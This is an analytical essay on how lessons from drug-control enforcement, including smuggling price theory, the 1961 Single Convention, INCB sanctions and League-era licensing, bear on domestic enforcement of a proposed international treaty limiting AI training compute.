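# Policing bans on lucrative goods: drug control and what it implies for a treaty on AI compute

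## Why a compute treaty would depend on national police, and how bans change prices

A compute treaty is a proposed agreement between states to limit the computing power that anyone may use to build advanced AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have published several drafts. As in older agreements on narcotic drugs and chemical weapons, governments make promises to one another that each must then enforce on the people and firms in its territory. A government can sign in good faith and still fail to do this, because some data centre owners, chip resellers and their investors may break the rules if doing so is profitable. They answer to national law, so stopping them requires domestic enforcement by the state's own regulators, customs officers, police, prosecutors and courts.

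*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that wants a halt to work on AI far more capable than people. Each state would promise not to carry out forbidden training or let any "entity within its jurisdiction" do so. Under an appendix, each state's own authorities would be responsible for finding chips, and other countries would check that they had not missed or deliberately hidden any. The national authorities could search distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. They could send in law enforcement where they suspected smuggling or concealment. The United States has turned treaties into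 rules for private firms before. Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

Other writers on compute treaties say less about how this domestic work would be done. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime that states implement at home and verify abroad, and warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records officials would use to track them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the technical feasibility of eight proposals but do not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. According to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals also depend on technology that is not ready, such as meters built into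 chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Until those tools are ready, enforcement depends more on people who inspect, search and prosecute.

### What a treaty would count

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, and data centres buy most of them. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would take roughly 16,000 years to do that many operations at its full rated speed, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

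Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues base the conversion on 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit arithmetic, where the same chip performs 1,979 trillion. An H100 counts as one unit either way, but a chip that is unusually good at 8-bit work counts for more under Epoch's method, so a treaty would have to choose one of the two measures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

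Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computing goes into them. But nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the treaty forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. Their draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Computing power is practical to limit because officials can count the chips that supply it. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and developers need thousands of them for an advanced system. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or some $31,000 each.

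A good that is costly, scarce and useful is worth smuggling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lists smuggling among the responses to expect, along with algorithms that need less computing power and new chip industries outside the agreement. The incentive to smuggle would depend partly on price, and economists who study drugs have a well-developed account of how bans change prices.

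### Risks and prices

In 1986 Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman published *Risks and Prices*, the first systematic attempt to relate drug enforcement to the price of drugs. They reasoned that drug dealers are in business to make money, so dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. For example, if police seize a third of all drugs every year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and they charge for the difference. Reuter and Kleiman extended the argument to personal risks. Dealers want extra pay for the risk of going to prison or being hurt or killed by another criminal, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do comparable work in safety.

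Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, revisited the theory after 25 years and broke down the retail price of cocaine in 1990. The drug itself, bought wholesale in Colombia, made up about 1 percent. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, compensation for physical risk 33 percent, and the loss of seized drugs and assets another 8 to 11 percent. Importing made up 12 percent, nearly all of it also compensation for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a lawful good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine rose in price by about $13,500 on the same trip.

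The estimate for physical risk comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when drug markets there were near their peak and had drawn in many violent young men, so it may not hold elsewhere. Prohibition, meaning a legal ban backed by criminal penalties, also doesn't explain the whole gap between farm and street prices. Coffee too costs far more in a shop than on a plantation, and illegal sellers avoid the taxes that lawful ones pay. Still, it is hard to think of a lawful powder for which more than half the retail price compensates sellers for danger.

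Seizures and prison risk would contribute to the price of smuggled chips in quite different proportions than they do for cocaine. The markup on a smuggled good is its black-market price divided by its lawful price, or by what the smuggler paid for it. The markup on cocaine is huge, largely because the drug costs so little to make, which is also why an exporter who loses a shipment in Colombia loses very little. A smuggler who loses an H100 loses about $31,000, before any legal penalty. Seizure should therefore hurt chip smugglers much more than cocaine exporters. The risk of prison, however, probably adds proportionally less to the price of chips than to the price of cocaine. Caulkins and Reuter note that street dealers take most of the earnings in the cocaine trade because their risk is spread over a few grams, while a smuggler's is spread over many kilograms. A hundred H100s are worth about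 $3 million, and one prison term spread across them adds little to the price of each.

The effect of enforcement on price also depends on where in the supply chain police apply pressure. Caulkins and Reuter consider heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the American border and $500,000 on the street, and suppose that better border control raises the import price to $75,000. If each dealer passes on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by about 5 percent. If dealers' costs instead grow in proportion to the value of the drugs they handle (more valuable drugs are more tempting to steal, for instance), the street price rises by 50 percent. Caulkins and Reuter regard it as an open question which of these happens. Price data from the 1980s and early 1990s fit the proportional version better, but prices were falling at every level in those years, and something else may have driven them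 all down together.

### A price formula

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put the same idea into a short model. Suppose that many sellers compete and that anyone can join them. Each unit that a seller sends to market costs c. With probability p the police catch the seller, who then loses the goods and suffers a penalty worth F, a sum of money that stands for the fine, the prison term or both. With probability 1 − p the goods get through and fetch the price P. The seller's expected profit on one unit is

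(1 − p)P − c − pF.

If that is positive, newcomers enter the trade and competition pushes the price down. If it is negative, sellers leave and the price goes up. The price settles where expected profit is zero, which gives

P = (c + pF) / (1 − p).

If a good costs 10 to supply and sellers face a one-in-five chance of capture and a penalty worth 50, the price is (10 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.8, or 25. In a lawful competitive market it would sell for 10, so the markup is a factor of 2.5. Of the 15 that the ban adds, 2.5 covers the cost of replacing confiscated goods, since sellers lose one unit for every four they deliver, and 12.5 compensates them for the risk of punishment.

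The original model has one more term, A, for what sellers spend to avoid getting caught. It covers bribes, hiding places, and the waste of working by hand or in small lots because a proper factory would attract attention. With A included, the numerator becomes c + A + pF, and p falls as A rises. A harsher penalty therefore also makes better concealment worth paying for.

The ban's effect on the trade as a whole depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price rises by one percent. Demand is inelastic at −0.5, where a one percent price rise cuts purchases by half a percent, and elastic at −1.5, where it cuts them by one and a half percent. The table applies both figures to the example, starting from a lawful market of 100 units and assuming that the elasticity is the same at every price.

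| | Lawful market | Ban, elasticity −0.5 | Ban, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Units bought | 100 | 63 | 25 |
| Total spending | 1,000 | 1,581 | 632 |
| Change in spending | | +58% | −37% |

The police do the same work in both markets, and people buy less in both. But where demand is inelastic, the remaining buyers pay so much more that the trade takes in 58 percent more money than it did when it was lawful. Since expected profits are zero, all that money is spent on running the business, including couriers, lookouts, bribes and lawyers. Each increase in enforcement draws more resources into smuggling. Where demand is elastic, enforcement reduces the trade's revenue, so sellers have less to spend on corrupting officials and finding new routes. Caulkins and Reuter make a related distinction about harm. Overdoses and dependence follow from how much of a drug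 people use, while corruption, theft by users and violence between dealers follow more from how much they spend on it. A ban on a good with inelastic demand can therefore reduce the first group of harms and worsen the second.

A ban can enrich the sellers who escape punishment without making sellers better off on average. In the example, a seller who escapes makes 15 a unit and one who is caught loses 60, so the average profit across all sellers is zero. If the government doubles the penalty to 100, the price rises to 37.5 and the margin for a seller who escapes rises to 27.5. Becker and colleagues point out that tougher punishment always makes those who escape it better off than before, because the market price rises to cover a penalty they never pay.

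They put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5, but warn that no reliable estimates exist because good records of illegal prices and quantities are scarce. Demand may respond more to price in the long run, because people take time to give up an addictive good. These estimates can't be applied to AI chips, because the buyers are mostly companies with budgets and alternatives.

Using the drug figure of −0.5, Becker and colleagues calculate that a ban is worth having only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to users. They are therefore sceptical of the war on drugs and favour a lawful market with a heavy tax, which can raise the price as high as a ban does and leaves the police with only untaxed sales to suppress. That argument applies to goods that society can tolerate at some price. If every extra unit does more harm than benefit, their equations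 put the best lawful output at zero, at least when enforcement is free. Scher and colleagues think training toward superintelligence falls into this category because they believe it could kill everyone. A reader who agrees can set aside the sceptical conclusion, but enforcing the ban would still cost money.

The draft treaty resembles the lawful-market approach in one respect. It lets owners keep their chips and use them in monitored facilities for permitted work, such as running existing AI models. A business that can get its ordinary computing lawfully has little reason to pay a smuggler's price, so the black market would consist mainly of buyers who want to do forbidden training or avoid monitoring.

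### When more enforcement does not raise the price

Drug prices in the United States fell as enforcement grew harsher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller faced more than five times the risk of prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the studies that try to measure the effect directly. They conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above those in a legal market, but they find little evidence that a greater risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies are few and all have serious problems, so they are only weak evidence that the effect is small, but they also give little reason to expect that more policing would make up for gaps in a treaty.

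Sellers may be slow to respond, which would help reconcile the falling prices with the model. Dealers hardly ever lose money, even when the risk makes the trade not worthwhile, so they face little of the pressure that drives failing firms out of business. People also misjudge small probabilities and give too little weight to distant punishments. Caulkins and Reuter still think the theory is sensible on average and in the long run, though prices may take a very long time to adjust.

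The size of the market also affects p. When a fixed number of police officers must cover more sales, each sale carries less risk. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows only fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter infer from this that a drug market may have two stable states. In a small market, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and modest policing makes each sale dangerous. In a mass market, each dealer faces little risk, and even a large increase in policing has little effect. In most models of this kind, a small market tips into a large one early, at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size.

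If this is right, enforcement is most effective before a market forms. LSD, ketamine and mescaline never reached the scale of cocaine in the United States, and police work may be part of the reason. It is equally possible that fewer people wanted them, and we cannot observe how large their markets would have been without enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter know of no democracy that has turned a mass market in drugs back into a small one. For compute, the theory implies that enforcement should start before dealers in banned chips become established, although smugglers already run a trade that evades American export controls.

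### Replacement, displacement and the source of the goods

The zero-profit condition helps explain why arrests so often seem to change nothing. After police arrest a dealer, the price still covers the costs and risks of dealing, so somebody else can take over the customers on the same terms, a process called replacement. Arrests reduce supply only to the extent that they make current and potential sellers expect a higher chance of capture or a worse penalty. In an old market, the supply of recruits can even sustain itself, as dealers whose criminal records shut them out of lawful work leave prison and replace those going in.

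A ban may change what sort of firm supplies a good. Becker and colleagues recall that when the United States banned alcohol, most lawful producers left the industry. Companies that were more willing to supply illegal bars, and better at evading or bribing the police, replaced them. These companies were presumably worse at making beer, because otherwise they would have led the industry before the ban.

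Displacement happens when enforcement in one spot moves a banned activity to another place, supplier or product. When one country suppresses a drug crop, farmers and traffickers elsewhere usually make up the shortfall. Buyers of the finished drug may hardly notice, because the price in source countries is only 1 or 2 percent of the retail price in rich ones. Caulkins and Reuter observe that opium prices in Afghanistan have swung wildly with little visible effect on heroin prices in London.

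Both mechanisms depend on how easily someone can start supplying the good, and that depends heavily on whether the good was first made lawfully. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made good into unlawful hands, as when a pharmacist sells painkillers illegally or a distributor ships servers to a front company. Illicit production means making the good outside the law from the start, as cocaine laboratories do. Diversion draws on the licit trade, which is the production and sale that the authorities permit and record. Every diverted unit therefore leaves a gap in someone's records, usually those of a firm with an address, a licence and something to lose. An illicit producer keeps no records that an inspector can demand, and can set up again elsewhere after a raid.

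With present technology, a black market in AI chips would have to rely on chips diverted from legal supply, because new producers could not start up elsewhere as coca farmers can. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret factories cannot make advanced AI chips today, and probably won't be able to for some years, because the plants are too large and complex. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

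This also makes the price formula less reliable, because the formula assumes that c stays the same however much the illegal trade buys. That is reasonable for coca, since more farmers can always plant it. It holds for chips as long as smugglers can buy as many as they like from a large lawful market at roughly the lawful price. If officials tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, smugglers would have to compete for whatever chips leaked out, and scarcity would set the price. Anyone in a position to leak chips could then make a lot of money.

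A compute treaty would also have to deal with a breach that involves no black market. The lawful owner of a registered data centre could use it for a forbidden training run. No hardware would be transferred or cross a border, so customs officers and sales records would not help, and the authorities would have to know what the machines were doing.

### Seven cases

The record of drug control is an imperfect guide to compute because the aims differ. A drug agency that halved consumption would have done very well. Scher and colleagues want to prevent even one successful breach anywhere in the world, so the total size of the illegal market matters less to them than how many unmonitored chips a single buyer could gather. A ban that raised prices and reduced trade might succeed as public health policy and still fall short of what a compute treaty needs.

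Seven cases can each test part of the argument. The selection leans toward goods that people were willing to take risks for. Domestic enforcement would probably look more effective if the selection included ozone-depleting chemicals, for which industry found substitutes.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the basis of modern drug control, is a test case for whether promises between states lead to police work at home. Licensed makers of hospital drugs such as morphine are a test case for controlling diversion, because they are few and have a lawful business to protect. The same is true of chipmakers. Cocaine has no comparable group of lawful makers for a regulator to put pressure on. It shows replacement and displacement at full strength, and there are decades of data on prices and arrests.

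Methamphetamine and fentanyl are synthetic, so governments have tried to control their precursors, the chemicals from which illegal laboratories make them. Precursor control is the closest parallel in drug policy to controlling the machines and materials used to make chips. Opium poppy grows in open fields where satellites can detect it, so Afghanistan's ban on the crop tests how much a government can achieve when it can find what it has banned and is willing to use force.

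The last two cases concern computers. China banned cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers around the clock to earn digital money. Like a limit on AI training, the ban applied to a use of computers, so it is a test of whether officials can find and stop such a use when it is profitable. AI chip smuggling is the only case that involves the good a compute treaty would control, and there is evidence on actual prices, routes and prosecutions. It is an imperfect precedent because American export controls aim to keep chips from foreign buyers whose own governments often want them to have the chips, whereas under a treaty those governments would have agreed to help with the policing.

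## The Single Convention: what states promised and who enforces it

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs came into force in 1964, replacing a patchwork of treaties going back to 1912, and had 186 parties by 2022. Its central rule allows people to make, trade and use drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis only for medicine and science. The parties promised to enforce the convention themselves. It is fairly exact about the laws they must pass but vague about how much effort they must put into enforcing them.

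### What each state must do

Article 4 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), as amended in 1972, places a general duty on each party to take the "legislative and administrative measures" necessary to apply the treaty at home, to cooperate with other states, and to limit drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". The limit covers every step from production to possession and use.

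The article does not set a number of police officers, a budget or a tolerable size for the illegal market, so a government can meet its obligations while drugs remain easy to buy. The negotiators knew this, and in 1972 they added a passage for countries that become important centres of illicit production or traffic "without any failure" to implement the treaty. A compute treaty meant to prevent every breach would have to require more of governments.

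Article 35 deals with police work. Each party must coordinate action against the illicit traffic at national level, assist other parties, and quickly pass on legal papers for prosecutions, all with "due regard" to its own constitutional, legal and administrative systems. Putting one agency in charge of coordination is optional. Governments must report their drug laws and important trafficking cases to the United Nations. They send wider information about illicit activity within their borders only "if they deem it appropriate".

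Article 36 requires each party to make it an offence to intentionally grow, make, possess, sell, transport, import or export drugs in breach of the treaty. Serious offences must carry "adequate punishment", particularly imprisonment. If a state finds a serious offender on its soil and will not extradite them, it must prosecute, so that traffickers cannot escape by moving to a friendlier country. But the article opens with "subject to its constitutional limitations" and ends by leaving each state to define, prosecute and punish the offences under its own law. It does not define "serious" or "adequate", and it sets no minimum sentence. States may also send drug users who commit these offences to treatment instead of punishing them.

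Courts have used this latitude to limit punishment for cannabis. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that punishing adults for privately possessing small amounts was unconstitutional, and South Africa's Constitutional Court reached a similar decision in 2018. Legislatures have used it both for harsh penalties and for decriminalisation. Singapore hangs people for trafficking more than 500 grams of cannabis. Since 2001 Portugal has sent people caught with up to ten days' supply of any drug to an administrative panel instead of a criminal court. According to IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), a commentary from a network of organisations critical of punitive drug policy, 69 jurisdictions in 39 countries have adopted some form of decriminalisation.

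### What the 1988 convention made criminal

The 1961 treaty mostly covered drugs and the people who handle them. By the 1980s governments also wanted to target the money and materials behind the trade, so they negotiated the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. INCB (2026) credits it with introducing new approaches to money-laundering, precursor chemicals and cooperation in criminal cases.

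Under Article 3 of the 1988 convention, states must punish anyone who organises, manages or finances drug trafficking, or who launders the proceeds. They must also punish anyone who makes, transports or distributes equipment or listed chemicals knowing they will be used to produce drugs illegally. These duties have no constitutional exception, unlike the duties to criminalise possession for personal use, conspiracy and incitement. Other articles require states to confiscate traffickers' profits and to let courts obtain bank records. A state may not cite bank secrecy to refuse a request for those records.

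These provisions are a better precedent for compute than the older ban on possession, because a forbidden training run would need investors, a building, a power supply and people to sell the hardware. Proving what a supplier knew would be the difficult part, because a company that sells cooling equipment to a data centre has an obvious lawful reason to do so, as does a chemical firm that sells solvents. The 1988 convention lets courts infer knowledge from objective circumstances, such as a buyer paying in cash and giving a false address. Many prosecutors would still struggle to convict a supplier who had deliberately avoided asking what the goods were for.

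### What happens when a state fails

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has thirteen members, whom a United Nations council elects to serve as individuals rather than as representatives of governments. Under Article 14, the Board can act if it has "objective reasons" to think that a country's failures seriously endanger the treaty's aims. It first asks the government, in confidence, for an explanation or for talks. It can then call for remedies, or propose a study inside the country, which goes ahead only if the government agrees and approves the experts. If these steps fail, the Board can report the country publicly to the other parties and to the United Nations. Finally, it can recommend that other countries stop exporting drugs to the country, importing drugs from it, or both. Each of these decisions needs nine of the thirteen votes.

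The last power is limited, since the Board can only recommend an embargo and the other parties may ignore it. IDPC-GDPO's *The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), the most detailed account of the procedure, notes that the Board has never recommended one. A 2012 estimate found that it had threatened action under the article about five times. Herbert Schaepe, a former secretary of the Board, said governments changed course because they did not want the Board to name them as treaty-breakers. He may be right, but the proceedings are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the threat worked or the Board accepted a face-saving promise.

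Afghanistan is the only country whose case has become public. The Board invoked Article 14 there in 2000 and was still using it five years later, when its president called the country by far the largest producer of opium poppy in the world (UN Information Service, 2005). In 2018, with the Afghan government's consent, the Board invoked a companion article that lets it recommend technical and financial aid. By then the treaty's main enforcement procedure had become a way to ask donors for help. That was probably the sensible use of it, because shaming a government that doesn't control its own countryside won't give it that control.

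States chose to keep the Board weak. A 1953 protocol on opium had provided for a binding embargo, and several delegations wanted one in 1961. The Soviet Union and others objected that it would infringe national sovereignty. The United States proposed one again in 1972 and failed for the same reason. A clause on reservations even lets states join the treaty while opting out of the main parts of Article 14. The Board also has little capacity to investigate for itself. INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025) records that it made no country missions that year because the United Nations was short of money.

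Adolf Lande, a United Nations official closely involved in the drafting, pointed out another defect of the embargo in 1962, which is that it stops trade in lawful drugs. Cutting off a country's imports could deprive sick people of morphine, but would not affect an industrial country that made its own. Traffickers would lose nothing in either case. An embargo on AI chips would hurt much more, because the buyers of concern want the very chips it would withhold, and hardly any country can make its own. Lande's objection would still hold for the few that can, so a treaty that relied on this sanction would have little power over the countries that dominate the supply chain.

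### Legal cannabis in Uruguay and Canada

In December 2013, Uruguay became the first country to legalise recreational cannabis nationwide. Registered residents may grow up to six plants at home, join a growers' club, or buy up to 40 grams a month from a pharmacy. The government argued that human rights obligations take priority over the drug treaties, and that taking customers away from traffickers served the treaties' aim of protecting health. Canada followed in October 2018 with licensed producers and shops. Its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, admitted to a Senate committee that the law would put Canada in breach of some of its treaty obligations.

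INCB called Canada's law a violation of "fundamental provisions" of the convention. Canada remains a party, exports medical cannabis under the treaty's permit system, and has faced no embargo. IDPC-GDPO found in the records of the 1961 conference that the Canadian delegate supported some reasonable form of enforcement and added that Canada had no reason to fear that anyone would apply it to Canada.

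Some lawyers deny that legalizing non-medical cannabis breaches the convention. *High compliance, a lex lata legalization for the non-medical cannabis industry* (Riboulet-Zemouli, 2022) relies on Article 2(9), which exempts drugs that industry commonly uses for purposes other than medicine and science. It argues that a cannabis industry qualifies if the state works to prevent harm and reports the quantities. But the exemption also requires that people cannot abuse the drug or recover its harmful substances from the product. An industrial solvent could meet that condition, but it's hard to see how a product that people buy to get high could. IDPC-GDPO, who favour regulated markets, think that the Board has the stronger legal case.

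Two stable democracies broke the central rule of a nearly universal treaty and faced few consequences. They did so for domestic reasons, because voters and ministers had stopped believing that the ban did more good than harm. Voters and ministers might turn against a compute treaty in the same way. But other governments would have far more reason to punish a state that legalised forbidden AI training, because it could endanger people abroad much more than legal cannabis shops do.

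### Bolivia leaves and returns

Bolivia took a more formal route. People in the Andes have chewed coca leaf, the raw material of cocaine, for thousands of years. Article 49 let countries permit this traditional use temporarily but required them to abolish it within 25 years of the treaty taking effect, by the end of 1989. Bolivia never did, and its 2009 constitution protects coca as part of the national heritage. The government first asked the other parties to delete the ban on chewing. The United States and more than a dozen others objected, and the amendment failed.

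In June 2011 Bolivia gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect at the start of 2012. It then applied to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that it would not accept the duty to ban coca chewing and other traditional uses. Under Article 50 such a reservation stands unless a third of the parties object within twelve months. Blocking the reservation would have taken more than 60 countries, but fifteen objected, and Bolivia became a party again in early 2013.

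The treaty survived, and Bolivia kept all its other obligations, including the ban on cocaine. But a minority of states large enough to block an amendment could not stop Bolivia from making the same change through a reservation. Drafters of a compute treaty could forbid reservations, but a state with one serious objection might then stay out.

### Federal law without state police

IDPC also lists 28 US states among the places that now regulate cannabis in some form. Unlike in Canada, federal law still forbids most of what these states' licensed shops do, so federal agents could lawfully raid any recreational cannabis shop in Colorado. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may ban even cannabis that a patient grows at home for personal use.

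Washington cannot order Colorado's police to help enforce the federal cannabis ban. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down part of a gun law that made local sheriffs check buyers' backgrounds. The Court reasoned that the Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states, so Congress may not conscript state officers to run a federal programme. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, added that Congress may not forbid a state to repeal its own ban. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering doctrine. A state can therefore repeal its cannabis offences and tell its police not to pursue them, leaving the federal ban valid but with few people to enforce it. The Drug Enforcement Administration has fewer than 5,000 special agents, while state and local forces have more than 700,000 sworn officers. Since 2014 Congress has also barred the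 Justice Department from spending money to obstruct the states' medical cannabis programmes.

Federal policy has been loosening as well. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest of five categories for controlled drugs, alongside heroin. The Justice Department proposed moving it to Schedule III in 2024, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to complete the move quickly. The change would make research easier and lower cannabis businesses' taxes, but recreational sales would stay illegal under federal law because Schedule III drugs require a prescription.

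Whether the United States is in breach depends on the article. The duty to punish in Article 36 is subject to constitutional limitations, and anti-commandeering is clearly one. Article 4 has no such exception, and under the general law of treaties a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach. INCB maintains that the treaty applies throughout a party's territory, including its states and provinces.

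Cannabis is among the hardest goods for a federal government to police alone, because it has millions of users and can be grown in a cupboard. Large data centres are few, and imported chips pass through ports where customs officers are federal, so Washington would depend much less on local police to enforce a compute treaty. Congress would still have to word the law implementing the treaty carefully. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's doorknob, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to reach such local crimes.

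### Whether the treaty works

In the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), INCB's president credits the conventions with sixty years of effective work, and the Board cites the very low diversion of lawfully made drugs. The Board has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict. The same press release also reports growing cocaine production and record seizures of methamphetamine in East and South-East Asia, which a critic could cite as evidence against the conventions.

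Neither side can show what would have happened without the treaty. Researchers normally measure a policy's effect by comparing places that have it with places that don't, but almost every country is a party to the treaty. The few that stayed out are unusual, and INCB's system for estimating each country's medical needs covers them too. Comparing the years before and after 1961 doesn't help much, because earlier treaties already controlled opium, heroin and cocaine. Countries joined at different times, but a government tends to ratify when it already means to act, so a fall in drug use after ratification might have happened anyway. Studies of legal cannabis in Canada and American states can compare the effects of domestic laws, but not of the treaty, because those places remained under it throughout.

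The broadest evidence comes from treaties in general. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies that tried to measure what treaties achieve and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results outside trade and finance.

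That finding would be bad news for the drug treaties, whose strongest sanction has never been used, but there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Most such studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. If a treaty changes what all governments regard as normal, outsiders change too, and the comparison misses the effect. Pooling also treats agreements as different as a tariff deal and a ban on torture as if they were the same intervention. The result on enforcement is the most relevant one for compute and perhaps the least secure. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little that they would not have done anyway. By the same logic, states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, and researchers may then credit enforcement for compliance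 that would have happened without it. I still expect penalties to help, since trade agreements let an injured country retaliate and drug treaties offer nothing comparable.

### Lists that lag behind the chemists

The Single Convention applies only to substances on its lists, or schedules. To add one, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the United Nations. The WHO reviews the evidence, and then the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states that meets in Vienna, votes on whether to add the substance. This process worked reasonably well for plants, but chemists can now alter a molecule slightly and sell a drug that is on no list.

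*Synthetic drug threats require a new international treaty* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, argues that a process that runs once a year and usually takes one substance at a time can't keep up with new drugs. Monitors have identified more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances, and in March 2026 the Commission added three drugs to the lists. CND Blog (2025), which publishes notes of the Commission's meetings, records 34 known variants of nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids. The Commission had added ten of them to the lists within five years.

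Brookings proposes a new treaty under which INCB could issue an alert requiring states to impose temporary controls within perhaps 30 days, while scientists completed a full review. States would control whole families of precursors at once, and chemical firms would have to verify their customers. Pill presses would carry registered serial numbers. Exporting governments would have to report risky shipments in real time, and customs services would share more data on cargo at sea.

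Governments already have some of these powers and could use them more. Article 3 allows the Commission to put a new substance under provisional control before the WHO has finished its review, and the decision takes effect for each party on the day it receives notice. The Commission also met in December 2025, so it need not wait for its main session each March. A country can also go further alone. According to CND Blog (2026), one delegation at the March 2026 session described its ban on the whole nitazene family, including variants that nobody has made yet. Provisional control still requires a Commission vote, whereas under the Brookings plan the Board could act by itself.

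A compute treaty would also need a quick way to revise its limits. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable systems each year. Delegating the revisions to a small expert body would be fastest, but states refused to give INCB that kind of power in 1961 and again in 1972. States agree less now than they did then. The Commission adopted its resolutions by consensus until 2024, when members first insisted on votes, and in 2025 they demanded a vote on every draft.

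## Licensed drug makers: where control has mostly worked

In the 1920s, much of the world's illegal heroin and morphine came from lawful factories. Drug companies in western and central Europe were licensed to make these drugs as medicines and could export them with little scrutiny. The Hague Opium Convention of 1912 had called on governments to control the trade, but some provisions required only their "best endeavours", and no international body checked the results.

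The League of Nations took on that job after the First World War. Its staff analysed trade statistics and found that at least 100 tons of narcotics went from countries with licensed factories to unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929, according to Renborg (1964), a former League official who worked on drug control. For comparison, doctors worldwide needed no more than 1.2 tons of heroin a year in the late 1930s.

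### How two conventions closed the leak

Under the Geneva Convention of 1925, a firm that wanted to export a drug such as morphine first needed a certificate from the buyer's government approving the import. Its own government then issued an export licence, and a copy travelled with the goods. Governments also sent quarterly trade statistics to a board of independent experts, a predecessor of INCB. The convention took effect in September 1928, and by 1933 the League's advisory committee reported that supplies from western Europe were dwindling.

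Some manufacturers responded by moving. At a conference in London, one southern European country asked for a share of the legal market and mentioned that it had exported more than two tons of morphine and four tons of heroin in the first half of 1930. No country's import statistics showed these shipments. (Renborg doesn't name the country, but it was almost certainly Turkey.) Western European firms had shipped their equipment there, and the government had licensed them without seeing the danger. The League's committee condemned the country's foreign minister in a public meeting, and the government cancelled the licences. Manufacturers then moved to Bulgaria, where one factory made 1,500 kilograms of heroin within months of opening in October 1931, until Bulgaria closed its factories too. Manufacturers kept moving for several years, but every new factory needed a licence from a government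 that the League could embarrass.

The second treaty, in 1931, limited production itself. The League's first draft would have divided the world market among the countries that already had factories. Other countries refused to give these producers a monopoly, so French and Japanese delegates quickly wrote a different scheme. Each government would estimate its medical needs for the coming year, and the total would cap world production. A supervisory body would make the estimates for any government that sent none, including governments outside the treaty.

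The 1931 convention also had a nearly automatic penalty. If a country's imports exceeded its estimate, the board notified the other parties, and they had to stop exporting to it for the rest of the year. The League's Assembly noted in 1934 that the board had already done this several times. This narrow penalty is probably easier to apply than the INCB's unused power to recommend a general embargo, because the board only has to show that imports exceeded the estimate, and patients can still get the amount their government said they needed.

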